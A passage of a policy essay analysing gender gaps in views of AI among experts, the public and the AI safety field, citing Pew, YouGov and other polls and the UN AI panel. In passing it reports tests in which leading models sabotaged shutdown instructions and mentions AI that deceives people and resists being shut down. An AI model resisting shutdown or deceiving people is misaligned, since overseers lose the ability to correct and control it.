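These findings are evidence against Sunstein's psychological account, but they are weaker support for the claim that officials should defer to public beliefs. Someone who reasons skilfully towards a conclusion that suits their group can still be wrong about the facts. Kahan accepts this, and warns that such reasoning keeps citizens from agreeing on the best evidence about dangers they all face. Kahan's preferred remedy is a democratic process that helps people with different values accept the same evidence, which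 is harder than either following opinion polls or ignoring them.

### The same gap, two kinds of advice

Suppose a city is deciding whether to license driverless taxis. Its safety agency estimates that they would cause 6 serious injuries a year, compared with 10 for the taxis they would replace. In a survey, women rate the risk of driverless taxis at 6 out of 10 and men at 5. On average, women expect 14 injuries a year and men expect 9.

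On Sunstein's view, the city should correct both groups' estimates, since men also overestimate the injuries. It should publish the estimate and leave the decision to the agency, which would probably grant the licence. If women still expect 14 injuries after seeing the evidence, that belief should not delay a service that would prevent 4 injuries a year.

Kahan and Slovic would want to know why people gave the ratings they did before the city decides. Some women may dislike being alone at night in a car with no driver to help them. Others may expect 14 injuries because they think the company hides its accidents. The city might then require a staffed emergency line and independent access to crash data, and let residents help set the terms of the licence. This would take longer, and if the agency is right, each year of delay would mean 4 more serious injuries.

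Like Kahan and Slovic, Sunstein could accept the emergency line, because safety from assault is a real benefit that the injury estimate leaves out. They disagree about the women who distrust the company's figures. Sunstein's approach treats the women's estimate as a factual error, while Kahan and Slovic's treats it partly as a judgement about who should control the city's streets.

To help it choose, the city could run an experiment in which it gives the injury estimate to randomly selected residents, telling some that it came from the company and others that independent inspectors had reached the same figure. If the gap closed in both groups, missing information was the main cause, and Sunstein's advice would work well. If it closed only among those who heard from the inspectors, the city would need to earn residents' trust first. If women accepted the estimate and still rated the taxis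 as riskier, the remaining gap would probably reflect harms other than crashes, or a different view of how much risk is acceptable.

Sunstein's advice also depends on how good the expert estimate is. A few years of crash records can show whether driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do. No comparable records exist for AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, so officials would have no reliable figure with which to correct women's pessimism or men's relative optimism.

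## AI experts: men and women in the same field disagree

Governments often rely on the judgement of people who study or build AI. These experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, and male experts are far more optimistic than female experts. Since both men and women in the field know the technology well, ignorance is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

### How Pew found its experts

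*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted from August to October 2024. No list of American AI experts exists, so Pew's researchers collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 conferences. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to trade events and meetings on the ethics of AI. The researchers identified 8,377 people who might qualify and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. About 12% responded.

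Pew could not weight the answers as it does in its surveys of the public, because nobody knows what share of all AI experts are women or work in industry. Each expert's answers therefore count equally, and the results describe only the people who took part.

Men made up 74% of the experts and women 21%. Two-thirds worked at a college or university and about a fifth at a private company. Many were early in their careers, with 40% still students and 40% under 30.

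### The gap among experts and the public

The table compares the experts with 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel, who answered the same questions in August 2024.

| Share who say | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| It will be negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
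| They are more excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| They are more concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| They will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |

The gap between men and women in optimism about AI's effect on the country is 27 points among experts and 10 points among the public. The expert survey included only about 210 women, but the margin of error on the experts' gap is roughly 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

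The gap is nearly three times as large among experts as among the public in percentage points, but not on every measure. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be optimistic. Percentages near 50% also leave more room for a gap than percentages near 15%. The standardized difference (d) adjusts for this if opinions follow a bell curve. For optimism, it is about 0.7 among experts and 0.4 among the public. For excitement it is 0.6 and 0.4, and for personal benefit 0.5 and 0.4. So the gap is at least as wide among experts as among the public, and probably somewhat wider.

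Views on AI still differ more between experts and the public than between men and women. Female experts were more optimistic about the country's future with AI than men in the general public (36% compared with 22%).

The disagreement between male and female experts also varies by subject. 68% of men and 42% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on schools, and 43% of men and 18% of women expected a positive effect on the environment. Women were more worried than men about biased decisions, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, but the two groups were about equally worried about impersonation and job losses.

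### Can knowledge explain the gap?

The gender gap in worry about AI was no smaller among the experts Pew surveyed, though nearly all of them (98%) had used a chatbot and 82% had worked on or studied AI for at least five years. If women worried more because they knew less about AI, the gap should have been smaller among these experts.

A difference in knowledge could still contribute to the gap among the public, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it. Experts were 39 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect on the country (56% against 17%). Even if expertise caused that whole difference, the 10-point gender gap would require men to be ahead of women by this fraction of the distance between an ordinary adult and a conference speaker:

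10 / 39 ≈ 0.26

The average man does not know that much more about AI than the average woman. Expertise probably does not cause the whole 39-point difference either, because people who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and people who work in AI have a stake in its success.

General education does not close the gap either. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026), a presentation of surveys by King's College London, reports that 30% of men and 18% of women in Britain think AI is good for humanity. Among university students, the shares are about six in ten men and four in ten women. In the United States, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found that gender was the only background trait consistently related to concern, support for AI's development, and views of its risks and effects. Education predicted only some of these attitudes.

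*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that how much people used chatbots and similar tools was the best predictor of their attitudes. Gender was the second-best predictor, and men were more enthusiastic and less concerned than women.

One small study appears to support the knowledge explanation. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked 139 students, most of them in computing or data science, to rate the risk in scenarios involving privacy loss, bias, autonomous weapons and other harms. Women's and men's ratings were almost the same (d = 0.06). But with so few students, the true difference could be as large as 0.3 or 0.4, which is more than the typical gender gap in attitudes to AI. The students also rated specific dangers, while Pew found its widest gaps on questions that weigh AI's good effects against its bad ones.

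### Sector, seniority and subfield

Male and female experts may know the same amount about AI but do different jobs. If men are more likely to work for AI companies, for example, the gender gap could reflect a difference in views between industry and universities.

Pew's figures largely rule out sector as the explanation. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at colleges and universities. Even if every man worked at a company and every woman at a university, this 8-point difference would explain less than a third of the 27-point gap between men and women. Most of the experts worked at universities, so sector can explain very little of the gap.

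Seniority is harder to check. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that women hold about 22% of jobs in AI worldwide but only 15% of senior executive posts. Pew reports results by age, a rough guide to rank, and age made almost no difference. Among experts under 30, 57% were optimistic, compared with 54% of those 45 and over.

Subfield is the most serious alternative. Pew's conferences included one on fairness and accountability, whose speakers spend their working lives on AI's failures, and women may be more common there than at technical conferences. Pew does not report results by conference. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of the women and 15% of the men worked on ethics and social effects, and that experts in those areas were 40 points less likely to be optimistic. Subfield would then account for:

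(0.40 − 0.15) × 40 = 10 points

That is more than a third of the gap, but it leaves 17 points unexplained. The same 25-point difference in where women and men work could explain the whole gap only if the share of optimists differed by 108 points between subfields, which is impossible.

Research on nuclear power shows that scientists' perceptions of risk can vary with both field and gender. *Politics and scientific expertise*, a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Comparing all male and female scientists could be misleading if a larger share of the women than of the men were life scientists.

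In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997) surveyed by post a large random sample of American Association for the Advancement of Science members in Colorado and New Mexico, all from its biological and physical science sections. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. Neither their level of scientific training nor their attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference.

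Gender and field had additive effects on perceived risk. Women saw more risk than men in the same field, and life scientists saw more risk than physical scientists of the same sex. If AI follows this pattern, women will be less optimistic than their male colleagues both among those who build models and among those who study AI ethics.

The nuclear study is a better test of scientific training than of knowledge of the hazard, since a biologist may know little about reactors. Pew's survey covers that knowledge better, because its respondents work on AI. Together, the studies are strong evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of the gender gap, though some differences in what women and men know could still contribute to it. Neither study shows what the cause is. Pew could not test for a white male effect among the experts, because too few Black and Hispanic experts responded.

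### Other surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey found less disagreement about which harm matters most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 researchers around the world who had posted AI papers online, 18% of whom were women. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, shortly before Pew's survey. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 8% of women and 4% of men mentioned bias.

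Women were therefore twice as likely to name bias, but more than nine in ten women named something else. Bias is also the only worry for which O'Donovan and colleagues report a gender difference. Almost all researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women agreed more strongly. So female and male researchers may have similar worries but weigh them differently against the benefits.

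Earlier surveys point the same way, though less clearly. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Men were more likely to expect the field's future impact to be good, and women were more likely to call its carbon footprint a major concern. But no demographic trait was strongly related to any answer. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, among respondents equally familiar with AI safety, men gave research on it a lower priority than women did.

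Such comparisons are scarce partly because few women are available to take part. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) omits a planned test for gender differences in experts' views because the sample, which included 32 men and 14 women, was too small. The margin of error on a gap between groups of that size is about 30 points, so even a gap as wide as Pew's might have gone undetected.

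### Whose views designers take into account

Pew also asked whether the people who design AI take the experiences and views of men and women into account. The table shows the share who said that designers do this very or somewhat well:

| Whose views | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 73% | 86% | 43% | 40% |
| Women's | 50% | 27% | 33% | 22% |

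Experts and the public, both male and female, think designers take men's views into account better than women's. The difference is 59 points among female experts and 23 among male experts. Among female experts, 64% said that designers take women's views into account badly or not at all. About four in ten members of the public were unsure.

These answers carry some weight because many of the experts design AI or work with people who do. They are still opinions, and the survey cannot show whether the men or the women are right. A man may overlook a problem he has never experienced, and a woman who feels ignored at work may assume that the product's designers ignored women too.

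Experience at work could well influence such views. Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed AI professionals and found that people from underrepresented groups had worse experiences at work than others did. But they recruited heavily through groups such as Women in Machine Learning, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to answer.

Doubts about the people who design AI might explain some of the gap in optimism. An expert who thinks AI products neglect half the population has good reason to expect less from them. That part of the gap would be a difference in judgement between informed people, and a course on how AI works would not remove it.

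### What a balanced panel would change

When a government appoints AI experts to advise it, most of the candidates are men. Pew's figures give a rough idea of how equal numbers would change a panel's outlook. If its members held the same views as the experts in the survey, the share expecting AI to be good for the country would be:

(63% + 36%) / 2 = 49.5%

With equal numbers of men and women, the share among experts would be about 50% instead of 56%, compared with 17% among the public. This would narrow the gap between experts and the public by about a sixth, from 39 points to 32.5. Even an all-female panel would close only about half of the 39-point gap.

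Balancing a panel of 12 by gender would reduce the expected number of optimists from 6.7 to 5.9, a difference of less than one person. The choice of individual members could easily matter more.

Adding members of the public would have a larger effect than balancing the experts by gender alone. If half the seats went to a gender-balanced group of experts and half to randomly chosen adults, about 33% of the panel would be optimistic, which would close nearly three-fifths of the gap between experts and the public.

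A panel judging whether a model can write malicious software does not need to resemble the public, because random citizens would be of little help. But forecasting whether AI will be good for the country also depends on what people value. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic argues that danger is real but that assessing risk always mixes science with judgement. The split among equally qualified experts fits that view.

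The best mix of members for an expert panel depends on the question. Job losses worried 56% of the public but only 25% of experts, and female experts were no more worried than male ones, so balancing the panel by gender would hardly bring its views closer to the public's. If the panel must judge whether companies will develop AI responsibly, the balance between academia and industry is important, because 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for one. Experts and the public already have similar views on regulation, since 56% of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

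Having more women on a panel can also influence what it discusses. Based on O'Donovan and colleagues' figures, the chance that at least one of 12 members would name bias as their greatest worry rises from about 44% with two women to about 53% with six. The gain is modest, but a panel can examine a problem in detail once one member raises it.

How a panel works affects whether such a point reaches everyone. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which members give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and may then change their own. A member in the minority can persuade the others without having to win a debate in person, and colleagues cannot discount the argument because of who made it.

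## AI safety research and campaigns: who speaks and whose worries count

The researchers and campaigners who warn of severe harm from advanced AI influence policy through research, open letters and polls. Unlike the members of government expert panels, they are not appointed, and most of the researchers are men. Critics say such a group cannot speak for the public. Polls that report women's and men's answers separately can partly test this criticism by showing whether women want what the campaigners ask for.

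### Extinction, loss of control and regulation

Three American polls from 2026 asked about AI in general and also about extreme dangers or regulation. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, ran *AI Crosstabs* (2026) itself, surveying 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels in June. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from its own opt-in panel around 1 April and named no sponsor. Quinnipiac University's polling unit telephoned a random sample of 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

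| Share who | Poll | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that Congress should address a serious risk of losing control of AI | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% |
| Agree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | AI Policy Institute | 83% | 82% |
| Want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | AI Policy Institute | 87% | 85% |
| Are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 45% | 46% |
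| Want more regulation of AI | YouGov | 76% | 76% |
| Think the government is doing too little to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 72% | 75% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | AI Policy Institute | 47% | 65% |
| Expect AI's effects on society to be positive | YouGov | 39% | 23% |
| Are very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University | 32% | 44% |

The margin of error on the gap between women and men is 7 or 8 points in each poll. The last three gaps are clearly larger than that, while the first six are well within it. American women are warier of AI overall, but women and men are about equally concerned that it will end the human race and about equally keen to regulate it. The survey in Spain and Germany likewise found no gender difference in support for stricter AI oversight.

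The wording may have hidden a gap on loss of control. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with a statement that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it. People without a firm opinion tend to agree with a statement when they hear no argument against it, and more than 80% of both men and women agreed, which left little room for a difference. But this cannot explain YouGov's result on extinction, where fewer than half of each group were concerned. Women were slightly more likely to be unsure, but even among people who gave a definite answer, the gap was only about 4 points.

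A more likely explanation is that people consider AI's benefits when they give their overall view of it, but not when they are asked about the end of the human race. In both YouGov's poll and Pew's, women and men differed more in optimism than in pessimism.

### Which harms divide women and men

YouGov also asked about specific harms, most of them much more immediate than extinction. The table shows the shares who were "very" concerned, and how the gender gap changes when those who were "somewhat" concerned are added.

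| Possible result of AI | Men, very | Women, very | Gap, very | Gap, very or somewhat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dependence on technology | 43% | 54% | 11 | 5 |
| Worse mental health problems | 38% | 48% | 10 | 2 |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 42% | 52% | 10 | 3 |
| Stronger social biases | 33% | 41% | 8 | 2 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 42% | 48% | 6 | 6 |
| End of the human race | 16% | 20% | 4 | 1 |
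| More power for technology companies | 45% | 48% | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful weapons | 43% | 45% | 2 | 3 |
| Help for criminals | 38% | 40% | 2 | 1 |

YouGov asked roughly 730 people about each harm except extinction, so the margin of error on most of these gaps is around 9 points. Only the top three gaps in strong concern exceed that margin, and only slightly, while none of the gaps in the last column does. Women and men mostly worry about the same things, though women seem to worry more intensely about some of them.

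Whether a harm is near or distant does not explain the pattern well. Women and men were about equally worried about criminals using AI, which already happens. The widest gaps were over mental health, relationships and dependence on technology. This pattern may not be stable, since the Maryland poll found almost no gap on personal connections and a wide one on jobs.

Men and women were both far less likely to be very concerned about extinction than about dependence on technology. These results give little support to the idea that men worry about catastrophe and women about everyday harms.

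### Bans and pauses

The AI Policy Institute also had voters choose between pairs of policies. "Ban" meant making it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, which resembles what campaigners call a pause. "Guardrails" meant compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models.

| Choice | Men | Women | Men unsure | Women unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
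| Ban, when the alternative was no regulation | 58% | 68% | 16% | 22% |
| Ban, when the alternative was guardrails | 21% | 21% | 9% | 17% |
| Guardrails, when the alternative was no regulation | 80% | 76% | 11% | 18% |

Women were more likely than men to choose a ban only when the alternative was no regulation, which 26% of men and 10% of women preferred. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for a ban mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated, and the gender figures fit that interpretation. A campaigner who cites the 68% as evidence that women want a ban should also cite the 21%.

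Women are more concerned about AI than men are, but less supportive of some safety measures. Men were more likely to favour shared international safety standards (62% of men against 48% of women), and the gap remains among people who gave a definite answer (72% against 63%). Men also gave more support to government testing of AI models for national security risks (64% against 55%), though much of that gap comes from women who were unsure. Distrust of the present government may contribute, since 64% of the women and 49% of the men disapproved of President Trump's job performance.

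A survey of 2,000 adults on superhuman AI, conducted in autumn 2025, found a clearer gender gap (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, published the results, though the report does not state who paid for the survey. Overall, 64% supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe. A pause was among the three most popular approaches for women but not for men, who gave most support to regulating AI like software.

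The poll also divided people by whether they accepted the development of superhuman AI under current conditions. The 64% who did not accept it thought that nobody should ever build it, or only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. Women made up 55% of this group. If women are half of all adults, the shares who held this view are:

women: 0.64 × 0.55 / 0.5 ≈ 70%

men: 0.64 × 0.45 / 0.5 ≈ 58%

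Another 16% of adults wanted companies to go ahead as normal or as fast as possible, and 66% of this group were men. By the same method, that works out to about 21% of men and 11% of women.

These gaps of 12 and 10 points contrast with the AI Policy Institute's result, in which women and men were equally likely to agree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. The question formats may explain the difference. Bryson Gillette's respondents had read about the possible benefits and could choose to go ahead, whereas the institute's respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure. Women and men may see the danger similarly but disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk.

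Both polls that asked about bans or pauses come from organisations with an interest in AI regulation. Bryson Gillette told respondents that critics warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, which could have raised support for a pause. Such wording would distort the measured gender gap only if it affected women and men differently.

News organisations have found a similar difference with milder questions. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress, and women were more likely than men to favour caution (Balara, 2025). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that women were also more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast, as they were in Pew Research Center's survey. In Europe, Social Europe's commentary *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a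 nine-country survey in which men viewed AI more positively in every country, and concludes that the public wants rules rather than bans.

### Who works in AI safety

The figures on women's share of the AI safety field are older and less reliable than the polls. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Their employer, the technology company AE Studio, ran the survey and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response.

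In AE Studio's survey of technical researchers, 84% of respondents were men, and men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1. That would mean about 9% were women and the rest gave another answer or none. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The survey therefore has no response rate, and it probably missed many researchers who do not read the forum. It also did not cover policy staff or campaigners, and women's share may be different in those groups.

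Newcomers include more women. At MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, the ratio of men to women was 4.6 to 1 among applicants for the winter of 2023–24 and 2.6 to 1 among those for the following summer. In shares, that is:

winter: 1 / (1 + 4.6) ≈ 18% women

summer: 1 / (1 + 2.6) ≈ 28% women

Women were about 20% of the winter trainees but 8% of their mentors. The mentors are more senior and have more influence over what the field studies. A rise in applications from women will therefore take years to affect the field's leadership, and will do so only if the recruits stay.

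Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied many of AI safety's recruits and donors. Women made up 26.9% of respondents to its 2020 survey, according to Bakker and Bos, about the same as the year before. The survey was voluntary, and many effective altruists work on other problems, such as global poverty.

News coverage gives women even less prominence. The Shorenstein Center found that in more than 78,000 American articles about AI, headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and men were cited as experts 4.3 times as often.

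The public mostly hears about AI from men, though these ratios don't show why. They count mentions rather than individuals, so a few famous chief executives could account for many of the headlines. The 14.6 ratio may therefore reflect who runs AI companies more than editors' choices. Journalists have more freedom over which experts to quote, but women hold about 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 15% of senior executive posts in AI, so the 19% figure for experts could reflect a preference for senior people.

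### The quarrel over present and catastrophic harms

Researchers also disagree about which of AI's harms deserve the most attention. Many of the best-known voices on present harms, such as bias and surveillance, are women. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. The systems misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women, but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

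The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and to take responsibility for the results.

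Critics object to the focus on catastrophe for two reasons. They argue that talk of extinction takes attention and money from people whom AI is harming now, many of whom have little power. They also argue that this focus suits AI companies. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and talking about what "the AI" might do can distract from what its makers have done.

Researchers of catastrophic risk answer that the size of a possible harm matters as well as its likelihood. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths is:

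0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

Extinction would also be permanent, so society could not learn from the first disaster. Critics object that nobody can measure the one-in-a-thousand chance, and that this reasoning could justify neglecting almost any documented harm if the imagined one is large enough. That is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone. But the danger has also become less hypothetical since 2023. The AI Policy Institute points to controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged instructions to shut down.

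In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is some evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not distract the public from other harms, though the two causes may still compete for research grants or time in parliament, which are limited.

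Some policies would serve both AI safety campaigners and advocates for women. Mandatory testing of AI products before release could check whether a model helps to make biological weapons and whether it undresses women in photographs. xAI released Grok's image editor without adequate safeguards, and a regulator with the power to check it first might have stopped the release. A law limited to weapons and loss of control would not have prevented this, so advocates for women have reason to care how legislators define "safety".

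There are women and men on both sides of the quarrel. Some women work on catastrophic risk, and many men study bias. Only 8% of the women in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named bias as their greatest worry.

### Can a mostly male field speak for the public?

Critics say members of the AI safety field have too little in common with the people they claim to protect. Few of them are clerical workers or have found a sexual deepfake of themselves online, so they may overlook the harms these groups face or rank them too low. They can then use funding and access to politicians that other groups lack to present their own priorities as the public interest.

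One reply is that arguments should be judged on their merits, since whether a model can evade its operators' control doesn't depend on who asks. Bryson Gillette's survey seems to support this reply, because people who knew more about AI found the case for caution more convincing. Among those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But the quiz asked whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured how familiar people were with warnings from the AI safety field.

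Evidence alone can't set research priorities. It can show that a model resists shutdown, but not that this matters more than bias in hiring. That judgment also depends on values, and people in a field who lead similar lives may not notice that they have made it.

Another reply is that the field shares women's wish for caution. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' survey supported pausing or slowing AI development. On this question, the views of a mostly male group are closer to the average woman's than those of many AI companies are, which is a form of substantive representation. The researchers also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, so they may be an unusual group of men, unlikely to resemble the unworried men behind the white male effect.

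People can want the same policy for different reasons, however, and those reasons affect what should happen next. If companies paused for a year and developed a reliable off switch, many alignment researchers might then agree to continue. But a receptionist who wanted the pause because she feared for her job would have gained only a year, as would her male colleague.

The most serious criticism of the AI safety field concerns its agenda. In YouGov's poll, 48% of women were very concerned about mental health and 48% about jobs, but 20% about extinction. Men showed a similar pattern, at 38%, 42% and 16%. A field that concentrates on extinction therefore has different priorities from the public as a whole, and replacing half its men with women who held the same views would not change that.

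People can agree with a campaign's warnings without sharing its priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Campaigners can fairly say that most voters want the government to address loss of control, but this evidence does not show that voters want it to come before health care or the cost of living.

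Men do not feel well represented by AI's mostly male leaders either. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 6% of men and 4% of women said that AI development is being led by people or organisations who represent their interests, while 49% of men and 45% of women said that it is led by those who do not. Most of the others felt they did not know enough to say. Yet both women and men told the Shorenstein Center that AI reflects men's needs better than women's. Many men apparently think the industry favours men in general without feeling that it works for them.

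In Bryson Gillette's survey, AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations were among the most trusted sources of advice on AI safety, though one in five people trusted nobody. This trust gives researchers a reason to be open about which of their claims rest on evidence and which rest on their values.

How representative the field needs to be also depends on its role. Campaign groups cannot impose rules on anyone, and nobody expects a group against drink-driving to resemble the population. Campaign groups do need to be honest about their evidence, their funders and the people they speak for. When a government lets the same people draft its safety rules, they should be more representative, because those they leave out cannot ignore the rules.

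### Efforts to recruit women

In November 2022, Bakker and Bos held a workshop on the gender gap at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam. About 60 people took part, around 40 of them women. Participants suggested recruiting outside science and engineering, inviting more women to speak, offering mentoring and adopting rules against sexual harassment. Some thought the movement should pay more attention to problems other than AI. Bakker and Bos stress that these were ideas from a short brainstorming session, not research findings, and they did not measure whether any of the suggestions worked.

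The comments on their post show why measurement matters. One reader argued that the movement will stay mostly male as long as it recruits from male-dominated fields. Another replied that as many women as men had come to a first event in London between 2016 and 2018, but that the women were much less likely to keep coming.

A modest difference in how many people return can have a large effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose that equal numbers of women and men come to a first event, and that after each event 80% of the men and 60% of the women return. After three rounds, 51% of the men and 22% of the women remain, and women's share of the group is:

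0.22 / (0.22 + 0.51) ≈ 30%

Wider advertising would do little for a group that loses women after they arrive. Organisers could find out whether too few women come or too many leave by recording who attends and comparing women and men from the same academic field. If the women leave more often, organisers should look at how people behave at the events.

Berg and colleagues also urge the field to recruit more women, partly because the women in their survey disagreed with the men on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. But men outnumbered women 9 to 1, so the sample can have included only about a dozen women, too few to show how women in the field differ from men.

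The share of women among MATS applicants rose, but the rise can't be attributed to any particular recruitment effort. Women who applied were relatively more drawn to AI governance research, and men to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Hiring more governance researchers would therefore probably both bring in more women and change the field's agenda, even if women and men within each speciality had the same priorities.

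## Seats on public bodies: the UN scientific panel on AI

Governments can insist on including women in the bodies that advise them because they appoint the members, whereas campaign groups choose their own. The United Nations did so for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 19 women and 21 men. A body can therefore be balanced even when most people in its field are men. It is harder to tell whether the balance changes the panel's conclusions.

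### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, provides for 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity. Under it, the Secretary-General recommends candidates based on expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and "geographical and gender balance".

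The resolution does not define gender balance, so a list with either 15 or 25 women might have met the requirement. The rules on nationality are stricter. No more than two members may come from the same country, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

Anyone could apply for a seat in the autumn of 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates in February 2026. The members then elected a man and a woman as co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

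The panel cannot set or enforce rules. Its annual report and shorter briefs on particular topics may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss the annual report at a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel therefore has influence mainly through the topics it picks and the evidence it presents to governments.

The US president's council of science and technology advisers has no comparable rule. The 2025 order that set it up asks for diverse perspectives but does not mention gender, and two of the first 13 members named in March 2026 were women. Many of the members are technology executives, and women hold about 15% of senior executive posts in AI. If the president had picked 13 such executives without regard to gender, the expected number of women would have been:

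0.15 × 13 ≈ 2

A body can therefore end up mostly male without anyone deliberately excluding women. The UN panel would probably have had few women too if the Secretary-General had simply picked leading AI researchers, 88% of whom are men according to the panel's own first report:

0.12 × 40 ≈ 5

The gap between 5 and 19 does not measure the rule's effect, because the UN also wanted specialists in policy, ethics and AI's effects on society, fields in which women are less scarce. The UN has also pursued gender parity in its own ranks for years and might have balanced the panel without the rule.

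Governments debated the panel's legitimacy, but no speaker mentioned women in the UN's summary of the debate. The United States objected that the UN was overreaching and asked for a recorded vote, which it lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on scientific excellence and independence. Britain said it would also depend on the panel's ability to reflect diverse perspectives, and asked the members to publish their procedures for handling disagreement. Several speakers wanted developing countries to have a fair say.

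### When should women represent women?

Descriptive representation means that representatives resemble the people they represent. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Jane Mansbridge (1999) argued that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks only under certain conditions. The table lists her four conditions and shows how well each fits the UN panel.

| Condition | Why a representative from the group helps | Fit with the UN panel |
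|---|---|---|
| The group distrusts those in power | People speak more openly to someone who shares their experience | Poor, because members have no constituents |
| The group's interests are not yet worked out | The representative can respond to issues that nobody foresaw | Good, because AI keeps creating new issues |
| Society has doubted the group's ability to govern | Seeing members of the group in office weakens the doubt | Partial, because women are rare among leading AI researchers |
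| The group has suffered discrimination | Its members have more reason to accept the institution | Unclear, because few people know who sits on the panel |

The second condition is the most important for AI. Mansbridge's example is Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993. When a colleague proposed renewing a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag, she persuaded senators who had supported the proposal to change their votes. No candidate had campaigned on the issue, so voters could not have chosen senators for their positions on it. Similarly, few politicians had a position on chatbots that undress people in photographs before Grok did it.

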